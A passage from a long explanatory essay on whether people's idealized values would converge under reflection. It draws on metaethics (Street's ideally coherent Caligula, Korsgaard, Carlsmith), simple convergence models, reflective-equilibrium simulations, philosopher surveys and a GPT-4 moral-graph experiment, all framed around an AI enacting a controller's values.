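Earlier experiments that Kuziemko and colleagues review had mixed results. In one from 2003, giving people accurate figures on who receives welfare and what it costs did not change their policy views, even though their initial beliefs were very wrong. In another, from 2013, poor people who learned their true place in the income distribution became more supportive of anti-poverty policies, since most had thought they were better off than they were. These experiments show that correcting one large mistake can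 change a policy view a great deal, and that correcting several smaller ones often doesn't. But none of them gave both sides anything close to all the relevant facts, so they can't show how much disagreement would survive full information.

### Brandt's test

The model treats the weights as fixed. If reasoning could change them too, A and B might agree in the end. Philosophers disagree about whether it can.

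Richard Brandt proposed a test for whether a desire is rational in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. A person vividly and repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind at times when those facts could affect the desire. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive. The test uses only facts and logic, without judging beforehand which desires are good.

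Many desires would probably not survive careful reflection on the facts. A man who has avoided dogs since he was bitten at age four may lose his aversion after dwelling on how rarely dogs bite. But a man who wants to see his rivals humiliated might picture the humiliation in detail and want it more. If his desire doesn't depend on a mistake, reflection can't rule it out.

Repeated exposure to facts can also change a desire without giving the person any reason to change it. A nurse who constantly pictures her patients' pain could become numb to it and care less. Brandt's test would then count against her compassion, although she has learned nothing that makes compassion a mistake. So passing or failing the test doesn't prove that a desire is good or bad. The test can also leave different people with different desires, which matters more for whether their idealized values would match.

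### The ideally coherent Caligula

In 1990, the philosopher Allan Gibbard described an extreme case, the "ideally coherent Caligula", named after a Roman emperor notorious for cruelty. This Caligula wants other people to suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, reasons flawlessly, and has no conflicting desires. In the weighted model, he gives other people's suffering a positive weight, while most people give it a negative one. If he had false beliefs about what hurts people, correcting them would only make him better at causing suffering.

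Sharon Street discussed the example in a 2009 paper on "ideally coherent eccentrics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that, if there are truths about what we ought to do, they depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. In Street's version, what a person has reason to do depends on the values that person already holds. People can be wrong about their reasons because they can miss what their values imply. Reasoning can show them what they missed, but it doesn't by itself commit anyone to a particular value. If Street is right, Caligula has reason to make people suffer. One claimed strength of her theory is that it avoids substantive assumptions about value while still letting people be mistaken. Greif's *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025) raises five objections to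 this and other claimed strengths.

*Moral Lottery* (2011), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, who also objected to Yudkowsky's theory, quotes one of Street's arguments and replies to it. Suppose there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Many sets of values are coherent, including ours, Caligula's and those of someone devoted to counting blades of grass, and each seems right to the person who holds it. Street compares insisting that we are the ones who see the truth to insisting, without evidence, that one has won the New York Lottery. Given the odds, she concludes, if such truths exist then we have probably missed them, just as Caligula has.

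Chappell replied that the weak point of the comparison is its assumption of equal odds. Every lottery ticket has the same chance because of how the draw works, but nobody has shown that every coherent set of values is equally likely to be correct. Someone who thinks agony is obviously bad has no reason to start by giving Caligula's view the same probability as their own. This is a good reply for those of us who already think agony is bad, but it wouldn't persuade Caligula, who can say the same in defense of his own values.

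### The reply that Caligula is missing a reason

Rationalists think that Caligula's reasoning must be defective somewhere. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, holds that reasoning about what to do commits anyone to certain moral rules, so a Caligula who understood his own commitments would have to give up torture. Moral realists instead hold, as Hopster (2017) explains in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, that torturing innocent people for fun is wrong whatever the torturer thinks or feels, so a person who values it has missed a fact.

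Derek Parfit's case of future-Tuesday indifference gives the rationalists some support. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a forum post about artificial intelligence, retells it. A man cares about pleasure and pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he cares as much as anyone. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday, although he has no false beliefs. Most people think he is irrational. If they are right, we can criticise at least one pattern of concern as irrational even though it doesn't rest on a factual mistake.

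Street defended the man with Future Tuesday Indifference. On one of her two readings, his preferences change at midnight, and he wakes up regretting the agonising operation he arranged. This is more a conflict between the preferences of his earlier and later selves than a mistake in either. Chappell replied, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that such a deep change of preferences complicates the case, and argued for an interpretation that differs from both of Street's.

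Even if the man is irrational, Caligula may not be. The man cares about his own pain on every other day, and nothing about Tuesdays explains the exception, so his other concerns give him a reason to drop it. A rationalist could argue that Caligula makes a similarly arbitrary exception, since he minds his own pain and other people's pain feels the same. But Caligula can answer that he never thought pain was bad in itself. He just dislikes his own pain and enjoys other people's.

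Appeals to common sense don't settle the matter either. Hopster reviews experiments that ask people whether, when two people disagree about a moral statement, at least one of them must be mistaken. The answers vary with the issue. In a 2013 study, most participants classed first-trimester abortion as a moral issue, but only 15 percent treated it as having an objectively correct answer. Between 60 and 85 percent did so for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday. People would presumably treat torture for fun more like the robbery. These results are evidence of how people talk about morality, but not of whether a perfectly informed torturer would stop.

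Hopster thinks constructivists can explain moral objectivity without facts that are independent of all attitudes. On his account, an objective moral judgment is one that holds from every standpoint. An objective judgment about torture would have to hold from Caligula's standpoint too, so the disagreement over whether Caligula's values contain some hidden commitment would remain.

### What the dispute means for a real controller

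Suppose the controller is Caligula and the AI carries out his idealized values. If Street is right, idealization leaves his cruelty in place, and everyone else's future is about as bad as it could be. If Korsgaard is right, he would give up torture once he understood what reasoning commits him to. That would help his future pass the tolerability test. But rules against mistreating people leave open most questions about how to fill a universe, so people who followed them could still choose very different futures.

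If the realists are right, the result depends on whether recognising a moral fact would change what Caligula wants. Some rationalists make it true by definition that it would. *What's Special about Humeanism*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Noûs*, points out that this is too easy, because every theory of practical rationality can make the same claim. For example, a theory might say that a person has a reason to do whatever everyone would approve of from some hypothetical standpoint. Real people may not care about that at all, but a supporter of the theory can say that responding to reasons is part of being ideally rational, and so an ideally rational person would care.

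The same move can make idealized values match. If "reasoning better" includes caring about other people, everybody's idealized values include concern for others, which is required for Smith's claim that fully rational people would converge. But the AI would then be giving Caligula a concern that he doesn't have and wouldn't accept. If he controlled the AI, he would have no motive to choose that idealization, and would choose one that corrected his mistakes by his own standards. This is close to Arbital's rule that the person being idealized decides what counts as a valid argument. Someone else setting up the AI might prefer to make him kind, but they would be replacing his values with better ones.

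Calling Caligula immoral doesn't change this prediction. A comment on the blog exapologist (2013) reports that part of Street's answer is to separate moral reasons from a person's overall reasons. Someone can then say that Caligula is doing wrong but, given what he cares about, has no overall reason to stop. His overall reasons are the ones that matter to the people living under him, because they determine what the AI does.

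Rationalists could still hope that greater intelligence would bring better values. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* disputes the common assumption that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, and uses the Tuesday case to suggest that a very intelligent mind might see that some goals are mistaken. Its author thinks the assumption might still be true, and puts the chance that AI ends humanity at about 8 percent. Philosophers remain so divided over whether intelligence would make a cruel mind less cruel that someone choosing a controller would be unwise to rely on it.

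The Caligula example shows that coherent, fully informed cruelty is conceivable, which counts against the claim that reflection must make everyone's values alike. It is no evidence of how common such cruelty is. Real people, including those with strong dark traits, have many conflicting desires. A cruel man may also love his children, want admiration and feel some shame, and on reflection these could lead him to question his cruelty. But becoming coherent doesn't always mean becoming kinder. If his cruelty conflicts with his occasional sympathy, he could resolve the conflict by getting rid of the sympathy. Which one he keeps depends on how strong each is, and on whether he sees the sympathy as his better self or as a weakness.

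## Whether reflection from different starting points ends in the same place

During reflection, each change of mind affects the ones that follow. Someone who decides early on that animals matter will read different books and find different arguments convincing than someone who doesn't. Two people's idealized values therefore match only if these successive changes lead both of them to the same values.

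### Three models of the path

Suppose a single number could describe a person's moral outlook. Nora and Sam start with numbers that differ by 1, and both reflect in steps. Real outlooks differ in many ways at once, but one number is enough to show what would make their outlooks converge.

In the simplest model, something pulls everyone towards one resting point, and each step leaves 0.9 of the distance that remained. The gap between Nora and Sam shrinks at the same rate:

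gap after n steps = 0.9ⁿ × first gap

After 50 steps, about 0.5 percent of the initial gap remains, so the starting points barely matter. Even if they had been 20 apart, the end points would be only about 0.1 apart.

If Nora and Sam have separate resting points, the gap between them settles at the distance between those points, wherever they began. Reflection removes most of their disagreement if the points are 0.2 apart, but triples it if they are 3 apart, and another thousand steps wouldn't narrow the gap. People with different basic concerns would have different resting points.

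Finally, suppose that nothing pulls Nora or Sam anywhere, and each of them moves 0.2 up or down at random at every step. Because the steps are independent, their squares add up. After 100 steps each, the typical gap (the square root of the average squared gap) is:

√(1² + 2 × 100 × 0.2²) = √9 = 3

The gap keeps growing, though more and more slowly. After 400 steps it is about 5.7.

The model with random steps resembles a picture in MacAskill and Moorhouse's Forethought essay, where walkers set out from one spot. They also draw it as a partly random walk. Walkers who keep going in slightly different directions separate even faster. If their directions differ by one degree, two walkers are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Both versions assume that no place attracts the walkers. If every path ran down into the same valley, walking further would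 bring them together. The picture is a good reason not to rely on present agreement, but predicting that people will diverge also requires an argument that their values have no such common destination.

### Moral truth as a common pull

The most obvious way people's values could converge is through moral truth. If moral realism is correct, people who reason well enough might all discover what is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that realism makes convergence more likely. But they expect the true moral view to seem weird or even alien to most people, because a truth independent of human wishes need not be close to those wishes. People might all come to believe it and still not want to act on it.

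Whether people would want to learn the moral truth depends on how moral belief relates to motivation. Internalists think that anyone who really believes stealing is wrong feels some aversion to stealing. If so, people might avoid learning the truth, just as some people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Externalists think that someone can believe stealing is wrong and be no less willing to steal, just as many people accept that they should give more and still don't.

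If internalists are right, avoiding the truth wouldn't change a controller's idealized values, which by definition are what he would want after learning it. But avoiding it might stop him from letting the AI act on those values. If externalists are right, the AI could predict that he and everyone else would end up with the same moral beliefs but want very different things.

### The choices that reflection leaves open

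If realism is false, people have no independent truth to converge on. MacAskill and Moorhouse concentrate on subjectivism, the view that what is good, relative to a person, depends on that person's attitudes. In its simplest form, the good is whatever you prefer now, and people's present preferences differ. For example, everyone cares much more about avoiding their own starvation than a stranger's. In a more sophisticated form, the good is what an idealized version of you would prefer. People could then agree if there were one correct way to idealize everybody. But someone who became a subjectivist because they doubted objective moral standards has little reason to accept an objective standard for reflection. They would more naturally reflect in the way they prefer, and other people would prefer other ways.

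Two people who reach the same moral theory through reflection could still have many choices left to make. Suppose both become classical utilitarians, who think the best future has the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. If they had a galaxy to fill, they would need to decide what pleasure is, which sizes and kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that no human has ever had. People who aren't utilitarians have even more to settle, such as whether beauty matters apart from anyone's wellbeing, how much of one good is worth giving up for another, and whether a thousand copies of a good life are a thousand times as valuable as one.

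People also have to choose how to reflect. They have to decide how much weight to give a simple theory when it conflicts with a strong intuition, how far from their present views they are willing to go, and when to stop. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last post in a series defending anti-realism, argues that no stopping time is right for everyone. If realism were true, people could keep an open mind until they saw the right answer. Otherwise, they have to commit to something at some point, and the post points out that they make commitments even when they design the reflection process. For instance, someone who reflects alone for years may get lonely, but companions may influence where they end up.

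The post compares coherent moral views to mountains hidden in fog. If the fog clears and there is only one mountain, everyone who wants to act morally will head for it. If there are several, some people will already be climbing one, and others may feel that any choice would be arbitrary. In the models, these cases correspond to a shared resting point and separate ones.

### Whether shared psychology or better advice could do the same work

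Even if there is no moral truth, people might reach the same values through reflection because they share a psychology. MacAskill and Moorhouse call shared human preferences "extremely underpowered" for producing such agreement. They liken two people agreeing on exactly which experiences are best to both picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. They conclude that a pull strong enough to make humans agree would have to come from the world itself. For example, the arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for any other, or having a good experience might by itself incline a mind to believe that the experience is good. Such a pull would probably work on aliens and AIs too.

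The comparison may overstate how hard agreement is. It suggests that people choose at random from every possible experience, but humans have similar nervous systems, so their choices would probably cluster. It also counts only an exact match as agreement, without addressing how much people would lose from a near miss. On the other hand, a controller with a powerful AI could create minds very unlike ours, and similar nervous systems may give people little guidance about which of those minds to prefer.

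Better advice might also bring people's moral views closer together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. If moral disagreement persists because ethics is too hard for human brains, much smarter advisers might resolve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person will be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. They think this would leave people with far fewer factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, but that people with different starting points and ways of reflecting could still reach very different conclusions.

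Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to act on it, and a controller could do the same with an AI. He could tell it to reflect on everything except his religion, or to assume that only biological humans matter. Even if he allowed open-ended reflection, its conclusions might not persuade him in the time he was willing to spend on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

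If everyone consulted the same AI, its slant might cause them to agree. According to the post on moral uncertainty, an adviser may never be completely neutral about values, since even its choice of words can influence people. Agreement produced this way would not be evidence that people's values had been alike.

### One person's many idealizations

All three models assume that we know how a person reflects. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks what would settle how a person reflects. He imagines a robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written into one part of its code, so its programmers could make it far more intelligent and check that the goal had stayed the same. Humans have no such part. Our beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, and idealization has to form a coherent set of values from them without an original set to check the result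 against.

A mind with full information might be very strange, so full information may not be a neutral standard. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This mind's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines, and it can't explain the appeal to him. When the ordinary Carlsmith is tempted to create a world of happy puppies instead, the larger mind says this would be a ridiculous mistake. The larger mind may have discovered something precious, or it may have gone wrong as it grew, and Carlsmith doubts that there is always an answer as to which. More information may also fail to resolve conflicts between his desires, and the order in which he learned things might change the values he ended up with.

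A person's own opinions about how to reflect could determine the procedure instead. But those opinions can conflict or be mistaken, and they don't obviously deserve more authority than the person's other attitudes. Suppose Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and also wishes she didn't want that. Most people would favor the wish, but Carlsmith asks why a desire should take priority just because it is about another desire.

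Another idea is to use whichever procedure the idealized person would approve of. Almost any procedure can pass this test. If someone brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips, you might well approve of the brainwashing afterward. It is also unclear when the checking should end. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought about a question for a thousand years, he would wonder why there weren't a hundred copies, or why they hadn't taken a billion years.

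Carlsmith leaves open that idealization is useful, since many different procedures might lead to much the same values, and even if they didn't, the results might have a lot in common. He thinks few of his possible idealized selves would try to eat as many bricks as they could, and none of the remotely plausible ones would want to torture cats. If other people's idealized selves would mostly agree, shared psychology may be much more useful for ruling out futures than for choosing one.

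### Comparing the spread within a person with the spread between people

As Yudkowsky's example of the copies of Fred suggested, some of the gap between two people's idealized values might also appear between two idealizations of one of them. In the model with random steps, Nora and Sam typically end up 3 apart, but two copies of Nora, who start with no gap, typically end up √8, or about 2.8, apart. Replacing Nora with Sam would therefore make little more difference than running Nora's reflection again. If Nora and Sam have resting points 3 apart, they also end up 3 apart, but every copy of Nora ends up in the same place, so it matters a great deal which of them is in control.

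Real people probably have a resting point and also drift randomly. If each person's random steps were 0.2, two copies of Nora would typically be about 0.65 apart, however long they reflected. If Sam's resting point were 0.2 from Nora's, he and Nora would typically be 0.68 apart, hardly more than her two copies. If his resting point were 3 from hers, they would typically be 3.07 apart. So to find out whether a controller's traits matter, we need to know how much idealized values vary between runs for one person, as well as how much they vary between people.

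If one person's reflection could end in very different places, that would be bad for everyone else. No controller could be relied on to match humanity's values, and luck or whoever designed the reflection procedure would largely determine the future.

How people reflect also affects the comparison. The post on moral uncertainty distinguishes conservative reflection, in which people protect their existing convictions, from open-minded reflection, in which they learn as much as they can before forming any. Conservative reflectors know roughly where they are heading. Copies of one such person would probably stay close together, but two people with opposite convictions would stay far apart. Open-minded reflectors are less tied to their starting points, but they run a greater risk of having under-defined values, the post's term for when small changes in the procedure lead the same person to adopt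 very different values with equal confidence.

### The order of arguments

Critics of coherent extrapolated volition have objected that people might come to believe almost anything if they heard arguments in the right order. If so, whoever chose the order would determine what people ended up believing. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Someone who read it at the start might dismiss every later argument for helping strangers, while someone who had already spent years helping strangers might find the novel shallow. Both could eventually read all the same books and still disagree.

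One reply is that people would learn that the order of arguments influences them and would correct for it. Most people don't want their values to depend on an accident of timing, so they would keep reflecting until they found values that didn't. A powerful AI might be able to help by simulating how a person would respond to each possible order, even though ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders.

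The reply works if most orders lead to similar values. If 95 percent of the simulated Noras cared about strangers, Nora could reasonably treat the others as accidents. But if half of them were egoists, knowing that order matters wouldn't tell her which half to trust. She could average their values or let them vote, but her choice of procedure might also depend on what she had read first. Carlsmith similarly argues that knowing in advance that the novel would make him an egoist doesn't settle whether he should read it.

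Whether the order of arguments affects Nora's final view also depends on the pull toward her resting point. Suppose an argument moves her by 1, and each later step leaves her at 90 percent of her previous distance from that point. If she hears the argument 50 steps before she stops reflecting, almost none of its effect remains. If she hears it five steps before, 59 percent remains, so her final view would depend on when she stops. Without the pull, the effect never fades. Only experiments can measure how strongly order sways real people.

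### Simulations of reflection

Philosophers have built computer models of how people reach reflective equilibrium between principles and judgments. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) simulated agents with opinions about some of seven sentences, which were linked by randomly generated arguments. Each agent alternately revised its opinions and its theory, looking for a simple theory that implied a lot and fitted its opinions, without moving too far from its initial opinions. Freivogel counted only the agents that achieved the best possible balance of these aims and whose theory implied all of their opinions and nothing else.

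Of 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one such result, and 77 percent of those led to only one. The others could end in several places because some adjustments were equally good and the program chose between them at random. Freivogel then compared 2,444 pairs of agents who had the same arguments but different starting opinions, and who each had only one possible result. Only 27 percent of the pairs ended up with the same opinions. Because random choices could not change where these agents ended up, the disagreement in the other pairs came entirely from their starting opinions.

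The agents did become more alike. Freivogel called two sets of opinions compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. Among the pairs he compared, 7 percent were compatible at the start and 31 percent at the end, although 17 percent of the initially compatible pairs became incompatible. In another test, he tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting opinions with each of 30 sets of arguments. For a typical set of arguments, about 870 starting points led to a successful result, and those starting points led to only 22 different places. This is evidence against the idea that reflection can lead anywhere. But for every sentence, some agents ended up accepting it and others rejecting it.

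Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) were more pessimistic in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. They simulated agents who consider cases one at a time, as philosophers often do with thought experiments, and who each have a rule for which cases to accept. When the rule conflicts with an intuition, the agent can ignore the intuition, change the rule, apply it more or less strictly, or postpone the case. The simulations had 128 possible equilibria, so two agents choosing at random would agree less than 1 percent of the time. Agents reflecting alone tended to diverge. They could do so even when they shared intuitions, starting rules and ways of handling conflicts, because two identical agents can still respond to the same conflict differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities agree largely because their members influence one another.

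The order in which agents consider cases matters much more in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model than in Freivogel's. Freivogel's agents consider all the sentences at once and can change their minds about any of them. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents can never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it, which helps each agent reach an equilibrium but also makes early accidents permanent. Freivogel's model seems closer to the situation of an AI idealizing a controller, because the AI could let him reconsider everything. In that model, starting opinions mattered more than chance.

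Freivogel's agents differ from people in ways that could make his results too pessimistic or too optimistic. The agents started with random opinions, whereas people share a psychology that might bring them closer. But the agents also accepted the same arguments and gave the same weight to simplicity, which people often don't. His sentences had no content, so the simulations can't show how far apart two people would end up after reflection if one cared more about strangers than the other did.

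## What happens when people do reflect

Unlike Freivogel's simulated agents, which reflected on sentences that had no content, real people reflect on questions they care about. Nobody has been able to do so for a million years with a perfectly informed adviser. The closest observations are of professional philosophers, who spend decades on arguments about what matters, and of ordinary Americans who used a chatbot in an experiment to work out what lay behind their opinions on divisive questions.

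### What philosophers believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey that 1,785 philosophers completed in the autumn of 2020, a response rate of 23 percent. Bourget and Chalmers invited faculty at philosophy departments in six mainly English-speaking countries, and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Each respondent answered between 50 and 100 questions and could accept or lean towards one or more answers to each.

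Some of the questions were about particular cases. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The experience machine would give anyone who entered it a life of pleasant experiences that weren't real.

Other questions were about general theories of ethics and wellbeing. Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Deontologists think some duties and prohibitions hold even when breaking them would have better results. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Supporters of objective list theories think some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

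| Question | Most common answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% |
| Experience machine | Would not enter, 77% | Would enter, 13% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% |
| Trolley problem | Switch, 63% | Don't switch, 13% |
| Footbridge case | Don't push, 56% | Push, 22% |
| What makes a life go well | Objective list, 53% | Satisfied desires, 19%; good experiences, 13% |
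| Eating meat | Permissible, 48% | Impermissible, 45% |
| Ethical theory | Virtue ethics, 37% | Deontology, 32%; consequentialism, 31% |

Philosophers agree about some particular acts but hardly at all about ethical theory. Among those who chose exactly one theory, 38 percent chose virtue ethics, 32 percent consequentialism and 30 percent deontology. Two of these philosophers picked at random would favor the same theory about 34 percent of the time (0.38² + 0.32² + 0.30²), compared with 33 percent if each had chosen a theory at random.

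The agreement matters mostly for the tolerability test, because a controller who shared the majority's views on abortion and capital punishment would spare others some things they object to. The division over wellbeing matters for the share test. A philosopher who thinks that only good experiences make a life go well might fill a galaxy with minds that enjoy themselves and do nothing else, and supporters of an objective list would think most of the galaxy wasted. Most philosophers would refuse the experience machine, but they could still choose very different things instead.

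Philosophers also disagree about whether reflection would change what anyone wants. 41 percent favored internalism, the view that moral belief brings motivation with it, and 39 percent favored externalism, the view that it need not. 70 percent thought two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, while 19 percent thought they can't. If the majority is right, giving everyone the same information would not guarantee the same beliefs, even if they all reasoned well.

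### Whether expertise and time bring them closer

If thinking harder about ethics led people to agree, specialists in normative ethics, the study of general theories of right and wrong, should agree more than other philosophers. They do agree slightly more on the two trolley cases. Among respondents who gave a definite answer, 88 percent of the specialists would switch the trolley, compared with 82 percent of other philosophers. In the other case, 24 percent of the specialists would push the man, compared with 29 percent of the others. Forty-nine percent of the specialists favored deontology, compared with 37 percent of the others. Bourget and Chalmers found no significant difference in support for the other two theories.

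Specialists in applied ethics were about as divided over eating meat as other philosophers, but their majority took the opposite view. Among the specialists, 41 percent thought it permissible and 59 percent did not, compared with 55 percent and 45 percent among other philosophers.

Even these modest differences may not come from reflection. By far the largest gaps between specialists and others in the survey were in the philosophy of religion, where 78 percent of specialists were theists, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. Some specialists may have become theists through studying the arguments, but it seems likely that many took up the subject because they already believed. Bourget and Chalmers point out that they can't tell from their data whether specializing changed people's views or people's views led them to specialize, and the same is true of ethicists and deontology.

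Bourget and Chalmers had asked 30 of the same questions in 2009. To compare the two surveys, they used only the 648 respondents from 2020 who worked in departments similar to those in the first survey, and counted people as supporting a theory only if they chose it alone. Support for deontology fell from 26 to 23 percent and support for consequentialism from 24 to 21 percent, while virtue ethics stayed at 18 percent, so none of the three gained. The share who gave some other answer, or several, rose from 32 to 38 percent. Part of that rise may come from the 2020 form, which made it easier to choose more than one theory.

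Bourget and Chalmers also looked at people who took part both times. Support for most answers changed by less than two percentage points, which fits the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. Among the ethical theories, consequentialism fell the most, from 29 to 24 percent, and virtue ethics rose from 16 to 19 percent. These are net figures, so they would not change if ten people abandoned a theory and ten others adopted it.

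The biggest change among these philosophers was on the trolley problem. Support for switching fell from 75 to 67 percent and opposition rose from 6 to 11 percent, so they agreed with each other less after another decade of thought. But this change may be an effect of question order. The 2009 survey had no footbridge case, while in 2020 some respondents saw the footbridge case before the trolley problem, which made them less willing to switch. Among those with a definite answer, 89 percent would switch if they saw the trolley problem first, and about 78 percent if they saw the footbridge first. (The paper's summary table labels these two groups the other way round, but its text and more detailed breakdown support this reading.) If half of the respondents saw the footbridge first, that alone would lower support for switching by about six points. Among people who answered both surveys and gave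 a definite answer, support fell by six points, from 92 to 86 percent.

### How much the order of cases matters

Carlsmith imagined a novel that would turn people into egoists if they read it early enough. Psychologists can test a small version of this problem by giving people the same cases in different orders. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, did this with professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The cases concerned whether it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, whether it is worse to do harm than to allow it, and whether someone deserves more blame when bad luck makes the results of their act worse. The order of the cases influenced all three groups' judgments to a similar degree.

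It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This result is more worrying for anyone who hopes that reflection will remove accidental influences, because reflective equilibrium uses principles to correct unreliable judgments. Here the accidental influence had carried over from the judgments into the principles, so a philosopher who checked one against the other might find that they fitted well.

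In the survey, the order of the cases made a clear difference only among philosophers who refused to push the man off the footbridge. Of those who saw that case first, 33 percent also refused to switch the trolley, compared with about 16 percent of those who saw the trolley problem first. Perhaps those who saw the footbridge case first wanted to be consistent, having just refused to kill one person to save five. If so, the order mattered because they were trying to make their judgments fit together, as people are supposed to do when they reflect. Both groups could end up with coherent but different views.

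Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether a little more thought would make people less susceptible to the order and wording of moral problems. They used the trolley problem and a puzzle about a disease outbreak, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers were no less susceptible to order and wording than other academics. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it, but the delay did not reduce the effects. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the effects also remained when the researchers accounted for participants' self-rated expertise and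 their familiarity with the cases, and later studies have confirmed the findings.

These experiments show that brief reflection doesn't eliminate order effects, even in experts. They don't rule out that long reflection would, because pausing during a questionnaire is very different from the simulation of every possible order that an AI might run for a controller.

Order effects also seem to be less common than the trolley problem suggests. Bourget and Chalmers checked every pair of their 100 questions in both directions, 9,900 comparisons. At a threshold where they expected one false alarm, they found two effects. In one, seeing the footbridge case first influenced answers to the trolley problem. The other linked two questions with no obvious connection. They had picked out nine other pairs of related questions in advance, including the footbridge case and ethical theory, and none showed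 a significant effect after they allowed for the number of tests.

In these data, chance can change the answer that about one philosopher in eight gives to the trolley problem, but the three-way split over ethical theory doesn't seem to depend on which question came first. In the terms of the earlier models, most of the spread on theory looks like a difference between people, not between two runs of the same person. However, the survey could only detect the effect of reordering questions answered minutes apart. A philosopher whose first teacher was a consequentialist might hold different views today if she had taken another course, and there is no way to test this.

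### How much the philosophers' disagreement counts against convergence

Philosophers know the arguments for the views they reject, and many have published replies to them, so ignorance of the other side can't explain their disagreement. They are also more alike than people chosen at random from around the world. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, about three quarters were men, and 80 percent placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the dominant style of philosophy in English. If people with this much in common still divide almost evenly over ethical theory, a wider group would presumably find it even harder to agree.

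Bourget and Chalmers's figures give little support to the idea that all this disagreement comes from one or two underlying disputes. They tested how well each answer predicted the others. Belief in God was among the best predictors, but it accounted for only 3.5 percent of the variation in the other answers. Ten well-chosen answers together accounted for 11.9 percent. The survey covered logic and quantum mechanics as well as ethics, so nobody should expect one answer to predict everything. But if a controller's AI settled whether God exists, philosophers would probably still disagree about many other questions.

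On the other hand, philosophers have had only a few decades each to reflect, with human brains and memories. People who enjoy disputes may also be more likely to become philosophers, and a career in philosophy may reward defending a distinctive position more than giving it up. The survey recorded which theories philosophers believe, which is only indirect evidence of what they want. A deontologist and a consequentialist might want nearly the same future and explain its appeal differently.

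How much the evidence should count depends on how soon reflection would produce agreement, if it did at all. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that ideal reflection would or wouldn't lead people to agree. If it wouldn't, they think there is a 99 percent chance that philosophers would be as divided as they are now. If it would, they expect agreement to take thousands of years, so they still see a 90 percent chance of today's division. The survey should then lower their confidence in convergence only from 50 to 48 percent. If they had instead expected agreement within a few decades, and so gave today's division only a 30 percent chance, their confidence should drop to 23 percent.

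The disagreement among philosophers is therefore weak evidence about what a million years of simulated reflection would lead to. It is much stronger evidence about a controller who thinks hard for ten years, takes advice, and then acts, because philosophers have done roughly that.

### Americans judging which values are wiser

An experiment with ordinary people had a more hopeful result. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, and said what the chatbot should consider when answering it. The questions came from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters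 of January 6, 2021 had used.

A chatbot built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participants. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things that people pay attention to when choosing and that matter to them beyond the choice itself. For someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, wanting a place that allows an intimate conversation is a value, but needing it to be open is not. Ninety-seven percent of participants ended up with a statement of their value, which they could correct. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values.

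GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. In one story, someone who had always relied on discipline came to see curiosity as a better way to get a sense of achievement. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers recorded a link from the first value to the second. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 100 links.

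Klingefjord and colleagues had expected conflict over abortion and found very little. They explain that some apparent conflicts were between slogans, and disappeared when people described what they cared about. Others were between values that suited different situations. When two values did conflict, participants could often agree on another that took account of both. The researchers left out the conflicts that remained unresolved, which they say happened about 4 percent of the time.

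At the end, participants saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 percent thought their own had ended up in a fair position. An appendix describes the same 89 percent as endorsing the winning value over their own. That is a different claim, because someone can accept that a vote was fair and still think the majority was wrong. Only the appendix's claim describes people's values moving closer together.

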